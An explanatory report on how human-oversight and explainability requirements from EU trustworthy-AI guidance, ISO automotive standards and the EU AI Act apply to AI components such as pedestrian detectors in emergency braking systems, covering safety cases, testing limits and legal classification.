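# Applying human oversight and explainability requirements to AI components in safety-critical systems

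## AI components and how safety is argued for them

An AI component is a part of a larger product whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A common example is the pedestrian detector in a car's automatic emergency braking system, which uses a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled pictures to classify what a camera sees on the road ahead. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the software passes a camera image to the network when radar shows an object less than four seconds from impact. If the network classifies the object as a pedestrian, the car brakes. The driver does not have to do anything and may not know that the car contains a neural network.

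European guidance and law call for human oversight of AI systems (people can monitor, interpret, override or stop them) and for explainability (people can get the reasons for an output in a form they can use). These requirements also apply to components like this one. Engineers have to fit them into an industry that already has its own division of labour and ways of arguing that a product is safe, most of which are older than the technology.

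### Who makes the detector and who answers for the car

Car makers buy much of a car from other companies, which Borg and colleagues sort into three tiers. Tier 3 firms sell raw materials and basic standard parts. Tier 2 firms sell components, often to several industries, and typically do not build them to automotive grade, so they do not sell directly to car makers. Tier 1 firms deliver finished modules and subsystems to car makers, and automotive quality and safety standards apply from this tier upwards. A Tier 1 firm can sell to many car makers but tends to have close ties to only one or two. Developers of driver-assistance systems are usually Tier 1 firms. The supplier therefore makes the AI component, and the manufacturer builds it into the finished car and is responsible for that car.

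A pedestrian detector is a component that takes in an image and outputs labels with confidence scores. Emergency braking is a function that combines the detector with radar, decision logic and the brakes. The vehicle runs this function alongside dozens of others, in traffic, with a person at the wheel. A wrong label causes injury only when the function acts on it and the car stops, or fails to stop, in front of somebody. A supplier therefore cannot tell from the detector alone how many errors are too many.

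### Levels of driving automation

The driver's role depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale for this is J3016, published by SAE International, an association of engineers. Its current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automated driving wherever a human could drive. The human role changes most across Levels 2 to 4.

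| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Supports both steering and speed control | Supervises all the time and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Does all the driving under defined conditions | Need not supervise, but takes over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | Does all the driving under defined conditions, and reaches a safe stop on its own if it cannot go on | Has no duty to intervene |

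Božović (2026) uses Waymo's driverless cars as the familiar example of Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. A typical Level 3 feature drives in motorway traffic jams and hands control back to the driver when the traffic clears. According to the 2021 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions*, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the person to take over.

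The levels describe the role the designers gave the person, which may differ from what the person does. A driver using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver even after they stop watching the road. SAE also states that the scale is not a safety standard, so a higher level is not evidence that a car is safer. The scale also does not determine how the law classifies a component.

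Emergency braking does not count as driving automation under SAE's definitions, which reserve the term for systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. A system that intervenes for a moment does not change the driver's role. Borg and colleagues put their braking prototype, SMIRK, at Level 2, but under SAE's definitions it can only be Level 0. The level matters for oversight because a Level 2 driver must supervise the feature while it works, whereas a driver whose car has emergency braking has nothing to supervise until the brakes come on.

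Functions at every level have an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which they are designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and traffic. One of SAE's examples is a feature designed to work only on motorways, in slow traffic and good weather, with clear lane markings. The ODD also limits what the evidence can support. If a supplier has tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight on straight roads, the results don't support claims about its performance on a wet bend at night.

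### Hazards, errors and the safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. Carmakers rate each hazard from A to D on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level scale, based partly on how well a driver could still control the situation. Level D requires the most rigorous development and testing, while hazards below level A require only ordinary quality management.

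A pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian who is there (a false negative) or report one who is not (a false positive). Engineers can usually trade one error for the other by changing the confidence threshold above which the network's output counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold gives fewer false negatives and more false positives.

Whether a missed pedestrian or a phantom detection is more dangerous depends on the human driver. Borg and colleagues concluded that phantom detections were the main hazard for their system, since a driver can brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, while a sudden stop for nothing may cause a rear-end collision. That ranking holds only while an attentive person is driving, and a Level 4 car has no one to make up for a missed detection.

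A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might begin with the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians within its ODD without an unreasonable rate of phantom stops. Engineers then split that claim into smaller ones about the radar, the detector and the brakes, until each rests on something an assessor can check, such as a test report. Some of the evidence for a trained component is new. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists data quality assessments, robustness evaluations, and performance figures under diverse conditions.

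### Three automotive standards

Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, divide the subject between them in road vehicles.

- ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a software bug or a failed chip.
- ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing is broken, because the function does not perform well enough for the situation.
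- ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both for AI in road vehicles.

ISO 21448 exists because of a gap in how ISO 26262 defines a hazard. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the definition covers only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". But a detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun may be working exactly as built. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe, then gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The hard part is dealing with unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of.

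Different standards can apply to parts of the same product. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on using sensors to understand the surroundings, as in emergency braking. It does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a pre-processing step within an AI system stays under ISO 26262 if the step contains no AI. The code that crops a camera image can therefore come under different rules from the network that classifies it, even when both are in the same unit.

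ISO/PAS 8800 centres on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, in effect the AI part of the safety case. ISO took this approach because it considered it impossible to set detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk, given how much the uses of AI vary and how fast the technology changes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticises the document for fixing what developers must achieve while leaving open how they can verify and measure it. ISO published the document in December 2024 and has listed it for revision since February 2026.

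A second criticism affects suppliers more directly. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the method works only if somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the component, such as a maximum error rate, and that existing standards do not provide this step for Level 3 systems. A supplier can measure how often its detector misses pedestrians, but needs such a target to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

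### Why code review and code coverage reveal little

Conventional software assurance relies heavily on code review, in which people read the program and look for mistakes, and on code coverage, which is the share of the program that the tests have exercised. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the three coverage measures that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units. Statement coverage counts the statements that the tests ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes they reached at each decision point. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter and requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the result on its own.

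These measures make sense when the rules are in the code. If no test has run the line "if the distance is below ten metres, brake", that rule is untested. A neural network's code is mostly a routine for multiplying and adding numbers, which runs in much the same way for every image and contains no such rules. The network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post using its weights, often millions of numbers set during training, so a reviewer cannot learn how it does this by reading the code.

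In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured the mismatch between code coverage and how much of a neural network is exercised by testing. For most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage, so testing would have been complete by the conventional measure. That input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Code coverage also gives no warning of failures like the one they found in a steering network, which correctly turned left on one image of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image.

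Parts of the older standard are still useful. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques for individual software units in the first edition of ISO 26262 and found that about 40% do not apply to a trained model at all. For instance, the ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. Other techniques carry over directly, such as testing at the boundary values of the input or injecting faults, and some need adapting.

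Salay and colleagues' deeper objection is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers first write a complete specification for a component and then check the component against it. With a trained model, a set of examples replaces the specification, and any such set is incomplete. Better engineering may not fix this, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest that a partial specification, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, could at least filter out some false detections. A trained model also normally keeps making some errors, even on the test set, whereas programmers can remove every error they know of from ordinary code.

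Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold. Their tool searched for inputs that both raised this share and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors in 15 networks. Later researchers have mostly doubted that high neuron coverage is a reason to trust a network. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that activating the neurons does not fully exercise the logic implicit in them. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), on machine learning in devices that stimulate the nervous system, includes neuron coverage only as a historical reference and describes it as not aligned with safety outcomes.

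In workshops for *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), people from the automotive industry asked what complete test coverage would mean for a neural network, and there is still no agreed answer. In April 2026 a United Nations working group on vehicle regulation circulated a draft catalogue of 23 risks of AI in cars. According to the document register GlobalAutoRegs, it includes insufficient test coverage and black-box behaviour. The safety case for a detector therefore relies on other evidence: the data that went into it, its performance across the ODD, and what the rest of the car does when the detector is wrong.

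### Users, decisions and signals

The guidance on trustworthy AI is written for situations where a person uses an AI system's output to make a decision, and it is meant to protect that person's ability to understand the output and disagree with it. The pedestrian detector's output goes to the braking logic instead of a person, and the driver gets at most a dashboard light that the manufacturer designed. Borg and colleagues observe that driver-assistance systems interact primarily with the car's other subsystems, which they consider appropriate because no driver wants separate messages from tens of subsystems.

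Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, checked the European guidelines and an American risk framework against automated driving. They judged every requirement transferable except human agency and oversight, which they marked as only partly transferable because what a person can oversee depends on the level of automation. Emergency braking is not on the scale of automation levels. Its supplier has to work out who counts as the "user" in the guidance, because the driver never deals with the detector and the people who do are engineers at another company.

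## What trustworthy-AI guidance asks about autonomy, oversight and explanation

The term "user" in this guidance goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, making AI systems transparent and explainable). *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reports that other frameworks use different wording but agree on these four.

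The group turned the principles into seven requirements. Autonomy and oversight come under the first, "human agency and oversight", and explanation comes under transparency. The other five cover technical robustness and safety, accountability, privacy and the handling of data, fair treatment of different groups of people, and effects on society and the environment.

A phrase like "human agency and oversight" is too general to check a braking system against, so the Guidelines also contained a list of questions. Organisations tried out the list in the second half of 2019, and fifty in-depth interviews with companies also informed its revision. The revised version, the expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, was published in July 2020. A team at University College Cork built a web version, which AI4Europe's *ALTAI Assessment Tool* describes as a prototype.

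Organisations fill in ALTAI voluntarily, ideally with a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. They may drop questions or add their own to suit their sector. ALTAI sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system assessed with it is trustworthy. An answer is therefore usually a "yes" supported by evidence such as a procedure, a log or a training course.

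### The people in the questions

ALTAI's glossary defines an end-user as the person who ultimately uses the system, whether a consumer or a professional, as opposed to users who support or maintain the product, such as system administrators and technicians. A "subject" is anyone the system affects. In a car with emergency braking, the driver is closest to an end-user and the pedestrian is a subject. The car maker's engineers, who build the detector into the braking function, don't clearly fit any of these categories. The accountability questions mention suppliers, but as outsiders who should be able to report risks. The expert group seems to have pictured an organisation that deals directly with its end-users.

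| Group of questions | What they ask | Person they presuppose | What could count as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and autonomy | Could the system confuse people, manipulate them or lead them to over-rely on it? | An end-user who makes decisions, and the people those decisions affect | A reasoned "no", or a procedure against the effect |
| Human oversight | Who can intervene, and can they stop the system safely? | A trained overseer | A stated form of oversight, training, a way to stop |
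| Traceability | Which data and which model led to an output? | A developer who keeps records, and someone who later reads them | Logs, version records, quality checks |
| Explainability | Do users understand the system's decisions? | A user who receives decisions | Explanations, and surveys of users |
| Communication | Do users know what the system is for and how often it is wrong? | A user who can act on the information | Error rates, training material, disclaimers |

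### Agency, autonomy and over-reliance

The questions on agency begin by screening for systems designed to interact with end-users, or to guide or take decisions that affect people or society. The expert group's examples are recommender systems, predictive policing and financial risk analysis. Several questions apply only to systems that behave like humans. They cover whether the system simulates social interaction, and whether people might mistake it for a human or become attached or addicted to it. A supplier of pedestrian detectors can quickly answer "no" to all of these.

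ALTAI asks whether a system could affect human autonomy by making end-users rely on it too much, and what procedures the organisation has to prevent that. The question is hard to dismiss for an emergency brake, because a driver who trusts the brake may look at the road less, even if the detector never shows them anything. But ALTAI gives no method for finding out whether this happens, or how much reliance is too much, so two careful teams could give opposite answers about the same car. A firm that sells only the detector may have no data on drivers.

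Another, catch-all question covers interference with the end-user's decision-making "in any other unintended and undesirable way". Sudden braking arguably belongs here, since it overrides a driver who had decided to keep going. It is undesirable if there was no pedestrian, so the answer to the autonomy question for this component depends on the rate of phantom detections.

### What oversight involves

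For human oversight, an organisation first states which form of oversight applies and whether the system is self-learning or autonomous. The organisation then states whether the overseers have had specific training, whether it can detect and respond to adverse effects on end-users and subjects, and whether there is a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. Finally, it describes any extra controls for self-learning or autonomous systems.

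The question about training is hard to apply when the organisation doesn't know who its overseers are. A railway can train its drivers, but a car maker sells to the general public, and the company that made the detector may never meet the train drivers or the car buyers. The word "safely" also matters more in a vehicle than in an office. A loan-scoring program can stop between two applications without harming anyone, but switching off a steering function halfway round a bend may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

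Some protections that an engineer might think of as oversight appear under technical robustness and safety, including tested fallback plans for errors and a procedure for results with low confidence scores. Neither needs a person at the moment of failure. A supplier that read only the oversight questions would miss the questions that best fit its product.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

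The expert group names three forms of oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, as when a car proposes a lane change and makes it only after the driver confirms. The group adds that such control is often "neither possible nor desirable". For example, no driver could approve each label from a pedestrian detector in the moments before an impact.

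Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Engineers do this when they track reports of phantom braking from cars on the road and retrain the detector.

Human-in-command is wider and means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society and the economy, and can decide when and how to use it. They can also decide not to use it in some situations. A company that keeps its driverless cars off the road in heavy snow is in command in this sense, and so is a driver who switches off cruise control when it rains.

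The three definitions overlap. Someone supervising a Level 2 feature fits all of them, because that person can correct the steering at any moment, watches the system as it runs, and can turn it off. ALTAI lets organisations tick as many forms as apply, so readers can learn little from a tick about what the person does.

ALTAI's definitions also leave gaps. One example is a person who watches a driverless car from a control room and steps in only in an emergency. The definition of human-on-the-loop covers the watching, but the only intervention it mentions is during the design cycle. The ability to override a decision appears under human-in-command. Kowald and colleagues place this remote operator on the loop, and their definition allows for intervention during operation, which is closer than ALTAI's wording to how most people would use the term.

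Kowald and colleagues also include a fourth pattern, human-out-of-the-loop, in which nobody intervenes, as in a fully automated section of a car assembly line. ALTAI has no option for this pattern, only one for self-learning or autonomous systems, which describes the machine rather than the people around it. The omission matters for emergency braking. In the last second before an impact, nobody may be able to intervene, but over months, the engineers who monitor and retrain the detector are on the loop. Both "out of the loop" and "on the loop" are correct descriptions because the definitions do not specify a timescale.

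Kowald and colleagues rank the forms of human oversight by decreasing human involvement, with human-in-command at the top, but a higher rank does not always mean more involvement in individual decisions. Their example of human-in-command is a regulator setting ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare, and their example of human-in-the-loop is a physician who reviews the diagnoses an AI system suggests. The regulator has broader authority than the physician but is much less involved in any one patient's care. A supplier's claim of "human-in-command" therefore does not establish that anyone can stop a particular mistake.

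ALTAI's glossary states that, all else being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance should be. This is the most useful sentence on oversight for components that nobody can supervise in real time, because it lets a supplier respond to the guidance without inventing a supervisor. It doesn't specify how much extra testing makes up for a given lack of oversight, so an engineer would have to get that figure from the safety case.

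A person in one of these positions may still be unable to do anything useful. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, writing about automated decisions, warned that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wanted reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds the engineering condition that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, proposes testing any claim of oversight for controllability, authority and contestability. None of ALTAI's oversight questions covers how much time the overseer has, which in a car may determine whether they can intervene at all.

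### Records, reasons and information

The expert group divides transparency into traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limitations.

The traceability questions suit an embedded component best because they don't assume it has a user. They cover whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a decision and which model or rules produced it, whether it logs decisions, and whether it continuously checks the quality of inputs and outputs. In its notes, the group suggests automated checks, such as detecting a faulty sensor or confirming that prediction scores stay within their expected range. For a pedestrian detector, good traceability would let an investigator trace a braking event back to the camera image, the confidence score and the version of the network.

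The only two questions on explainability are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to check whether they understand the decisions. The surrounding text calls more broadly for explanations that people "directly and indirectly affected" can understand, so that they can contest a decision. Neither question covers affected people who are not users, such as a pedestrian whom a car failed to detect.

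The glossary narrows explainability further by defining it as being intelligible to non-experts. By that definition, a picture showing which parts of an image a network responded to would not count if only an engineer could read it, even though an engineer may be the only person in a position to use it. A footnote covers a case closer to a supplier's, where developers have no direct contact with users. The organisation then has to make sure that users understand the system and pass any misunderstandings back to the development team. This assumes that developers and users belong to, or at least answer to, one organisation.

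The group accepts that nobody can always explain why a model produced a given output. For such black boxes, it suggests traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. It also says that explainability matters more when a wrong output would have more severe consequences. A pedestrian detector is a black box whose errors can kill, so explaining its outputs is more important than for most systems, and also harder. Records are a practical substitute for an explanation but don't provide the same information. A log can show that version 4.2 gave a pedestrian a score just below the threshold, but not what about the pedestrian lowered the score.

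The questions on communication are the most conventional, and cover much the same ground as a good owner's manual. Users should know the system's purpose, benefits, technical limitations and risks, including its accuracy or error rates, and should have suitable training material. The question of whether people know they are interacting with an AI system and not a human is plainly meant for chatbots. An AI component's error rate per image means nothing to a driver, so someone has to convert it into a statement about the car, for instance that emergency braking may not work in heavy rain.

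### Four notions that the headings run together

"Human agency and oversight" is one requirement in the Guidelines, but Kowald and colleagues distinguish the two terms, which people sometimes treat as synonyms. Agency is the broad idea that people should control important parts of their lives. An AI system can undermine that control by deceiving or manipulating them. Oversight is narrower and concerns how people supervise a system in use, which is one way of protecting agency.

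Transparency and explainability are also easy to confuse. In ALTAI, transparency is the broader concept and includes records and general information about the system, while explainability concerns how the system works and why it produces its outputs. Kowald and colleagues combine the two in a single requirement, so readers comparing the documents need to check which meaning applies.

A design can meet one of these demands and fail another:

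- A car stores the image, score and model version behind every braking decision, but nobody on board can cancel the braking. It is fully traceable, and in the moment there is no oversight.
- A lane-keeping feature switches off when the driver touches the brake, but it keeps no records. The driver can stop it, and nobody can later establish why it steered left.
- A manufacturer publishes its detector's error rates in rain, at night and in snow, yet cannot say why the detector missed one particular person. That is transparency without an explanation of the output.
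- A remote operator can halt a driverless taxi, while the passenger has no information and no means of asking it to stop. The taxi is under human oversight, but the passenger's agency is poor.
- A dashboard gives a fluent reason for every manoeuvre, and the driver gradually stops checking the road. Here the explanation itself may weaken the driver's judgement.

In the last case, the same feature would justify a "yes" under explainability but raise a problem under over-reliance. The expert group expected such conflicts between requirements. It asks organisations to identify the trade-offs, evaluate the risk to safety and fundamental rights, and document the decision.

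### How later frameworks word the demands

Later documents are also mostly voluntary, but they differ in whom they address. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses organisations. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents* summarises two of its provisions. Govern 2.1 calls for clear, documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and Map 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. A supplier can do all this without identifying an end-user, so the wording is easier to apply to a component than ALTAI's. It is also easier to satisfy on paper, since a well-documented process may still give the driver no time to react.

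*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a much longer catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. It is for developers and the assessors who examine their work. "Autonomy and control" and "transparency" are separate dimensions among its six. The first covers dividing tasks responsibly between people and the AI application, and informing and empowering people.

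Under transparency, Poretschkin and colleagues assess what users and affected persons can understand separately from what experts can understand, and treat auditability as a further area of risk. This separation fixes the defect in ALTAI's glossary by allowing for explanations that only an engineer can follow. The procedure is also stricter, as assessors analyse how much protection the application needs, set objectives and criteria, and then examine measures in the data, the AI component, its embedding and its operation. "Embedding" is a useful category for a detector because the radar check or braking logic around a network may do more for safety than a change to the network. The catalogue cannot supply universal thresholds, and Poretschkin and colleagues stress that quality criteria depend heavily on the application.

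In September 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 6254 on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models and AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It remains current, though as a Technical Specification it has less standing than a full International Standard. TS 6254 starts with what different stakeholders want an explanation for, and its stakeholders include industry, academia and policy makers as well as end users. It then describes methods that can serve those objectives and when in a system's life cycle they apply. Its audience therefore includes a car maker's engineer who needs to find the cause of a phantom detection, whereas ALTAI's two questions would cover that engineer only if he or she counted as a "user".

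Standards for human oversight are at an earlier stage. DIN, the German standards institute, lists ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), as a November 2025 draft open for comment until 16 February 2026. A parallel European project, Part 3 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets out terminology, requirements and guidance on human oversight for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN (2026) published the draft of Part 3 in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

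*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies these two projects as the standards meant to guide compliance tests for oversight, partly on the basis of the EU AI Act. The European draft is not specific to any sector, so even once it is final, the car industry will have to work out for itself what overseeing a pedestrian detector means.

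## When EU law makes the requirements binding on a component

ALTAI is voluntary and the draft standards are not yet final, but the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes transparency and human oversight legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Whether a component is high-risk depends on what it does and which product it is part of. A further rule determines whether the duties apply to it directly, and they do not apply directly to car components.

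*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, reworded the definition of a safety component and moved machinery from one part of the Act's product list to another.

Most duties in the Act fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. The definition of deployer excludes personal use, so it can cover a railway company but not a family driving its own car. How a supplier and a manufacturer share the provider's duties depends partly on Article 25.

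### Human oversight under Article 14

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

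- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Much of this resembles ALTAI's questions on oversight. As in ALTAI, nothing specifies how much time the person must have to react.

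Under Article 14(3), a provider can build an oversight measure into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a train, for example, the provider could build in a cab button that cancels an AI braking command, and the railway company would train drivers to use it. The provider has to identify the measure in both cases, so it cannot sell the system and leave the deployer to work out how to supervise it.

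A privately owned car has no deployer in the Act's sense, so nobody has a duty to carry out the measures that a provider leaves to deployers. In practice, the provider would have to rely on measures it can build in.

The Article's explanatory text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, suggests what else a built-in measure could be. Where appropriate, a system should have operational constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. For a braking component, one such constraint might be a fixed limit on how long the brakes can act on the network's output alone. This limit works even if nobody is watching, but it may not be enough by itself, since the recital lists such constraints together with responsiveness to the operator.

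There is no settled way to check compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a car has a stop button, but finding out whether drivers press it in time would take an experiment.

### Transparency under Article 13

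Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain. For a pedestrian detector, they would include its intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that affect accuracy, such as a low sun. They would also describe risks from foreseeable misuse, the oversight measures, the hardware the system needs, and its maintenance.

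The instructions must cover two items only "when appropriate". One is performance for specific groups of people, which for a detector might mean children or wheelchair users. The other is specifications for the input data. A camera supplier and a car maker would probably want to exchange those specifications anyway, because a detector trained on images from one camera may do worse with another.

The transparency requirements impose only a limited duty to explain individual outputs. The provider must describe the system's technical ability to give information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". If a detector has no such ability, the provider arguably has nothing to describe, but would still have to make the output interpretable, for instance by documenting what a confidence score of 0.7 means and when the braking logic should ignore it.

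### The right to an explanation stops short of products

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, law enforcement and border control. It also lists critical infrastructure, but the right does not cover those systems.

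The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to AI systems listed in Annex III. Components that are high-risk because of product safety law come under Annex I instead. A system can fall under both annexes, in which case the right might apply, but braking for pedestrians is not one of the uses in Annex III. A pedestrian whom a car failed to detect therefore cannot use Article 86 to obtain an explanation.

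### How a component becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and a component has to meet both. As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out:

1. The AI system's intended use is as a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or the system is itself such a product.
2. Those laws require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside body checks it against the legal requirements.

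An AI system's classification as high-risk does not depend on whether the supplier sells it separately or inside the finished product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that a software update or a remote service can also be high-risk.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the draft guidelines, reports that human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot also use that oversight to argue that its system isn't high-risk. That presumably rules out the argument that lane assistance is harmless because the driver is holding the wheel.

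Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, instead of using a third party, if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. In the Commission's draft, the product's AI safety component can be high-risk even when the manufacturer has this option. Recital 20 of the 2026 Regulation confirms that the manufacturer can still use the option when the component is high-risk.

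### What counts as a safety component

Under the 2024 Act, a component qualified if it either fulfilled "a safety function" for a product or an AI system, or endangered "the health and safety of persons or property" when it failed or malfunctioned. The Act did not define a safety function.

The amended definition keeps both tests and explains that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. In recital 7, the European Union argues that the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the recital, the provider determines the system's purpose. Neither being part of a regulated product nor having a purpose limited to user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience is enough to give a system a safety function.

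The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces:

- Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) brings a system back in if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
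- Article 6(1c) concerns products that need third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health and safety. They no longer meet the second condition.

Article 6(1b) narrows the exclusion, so a convenience feature stays outside the high-risk class only if its failure would not endanger anyone. The definition covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A parking aid that could damage a garage door but not hurt anyone might therefore stay outside the class, although that reading is untested.

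The two tests depend on different evidence. In the Commission's draft, the evidence for a system's purpose is its instructions, technical documentation and marketing, all of which the provider writes. The evidence for the consequences of failure is the system's architecture and analyses of how it can fail. For example, a provider can describe steering assistance as a comfort feature, but that doesn't change the consequences if the system makes the car swerve.

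In the draft, the European Commission also interprets failure broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and performance that drifts over time, as long as the danger is more than theoretical. The draft would therefore cover a detector that misses a pedestrian even though nothing is broken, which ISO 26262 does not.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the Act has two sections, and the requirements for a high-risk component depend on which one lists the law for its product. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 apply directly to high-risk systems in these products from 2 August 2028. Under the 2024 timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

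Legislators justified the delay partly by the lack of standards. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU has published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers still have none for oversight or transparency.

Two provisions may relax the rules for Section A. A provider that has put a model of a high-risk system on the market before August 2028 can keep selling units of that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. The 2026 Regulation leaves unclear whether retraining a network on new data counts as a significant change. The Commission must also adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that limit individual requirements, possibly including Articles 13 and 14, where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection.

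Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. For products covered by these laws, only the Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing (Article 60a) and Articles 102 to 112 apply. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes, apply only to the extent that sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly.

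The requirements are meant to apply through sector law instead. Articles 102 to 109 of the Act each amend an existing law for a type of product. The European Commission's *Article 109* page gives the amendment to Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety. When the Commission adopts implementing acts about AI safety components under that Regulation, the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, "shall be taken into account". The Future of Life Institute reproduces the same instruction for delegated acts under Regulation 2018/858, which governs the approval of new vehicle models.

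"Taken into account" is a weaker duty than "apply". The Commission has to consider human oversight when it writes rules for AI in cars, but it seems free to adapt the requirement to driving. The duty is stronger for machinery, where the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the high-risk requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

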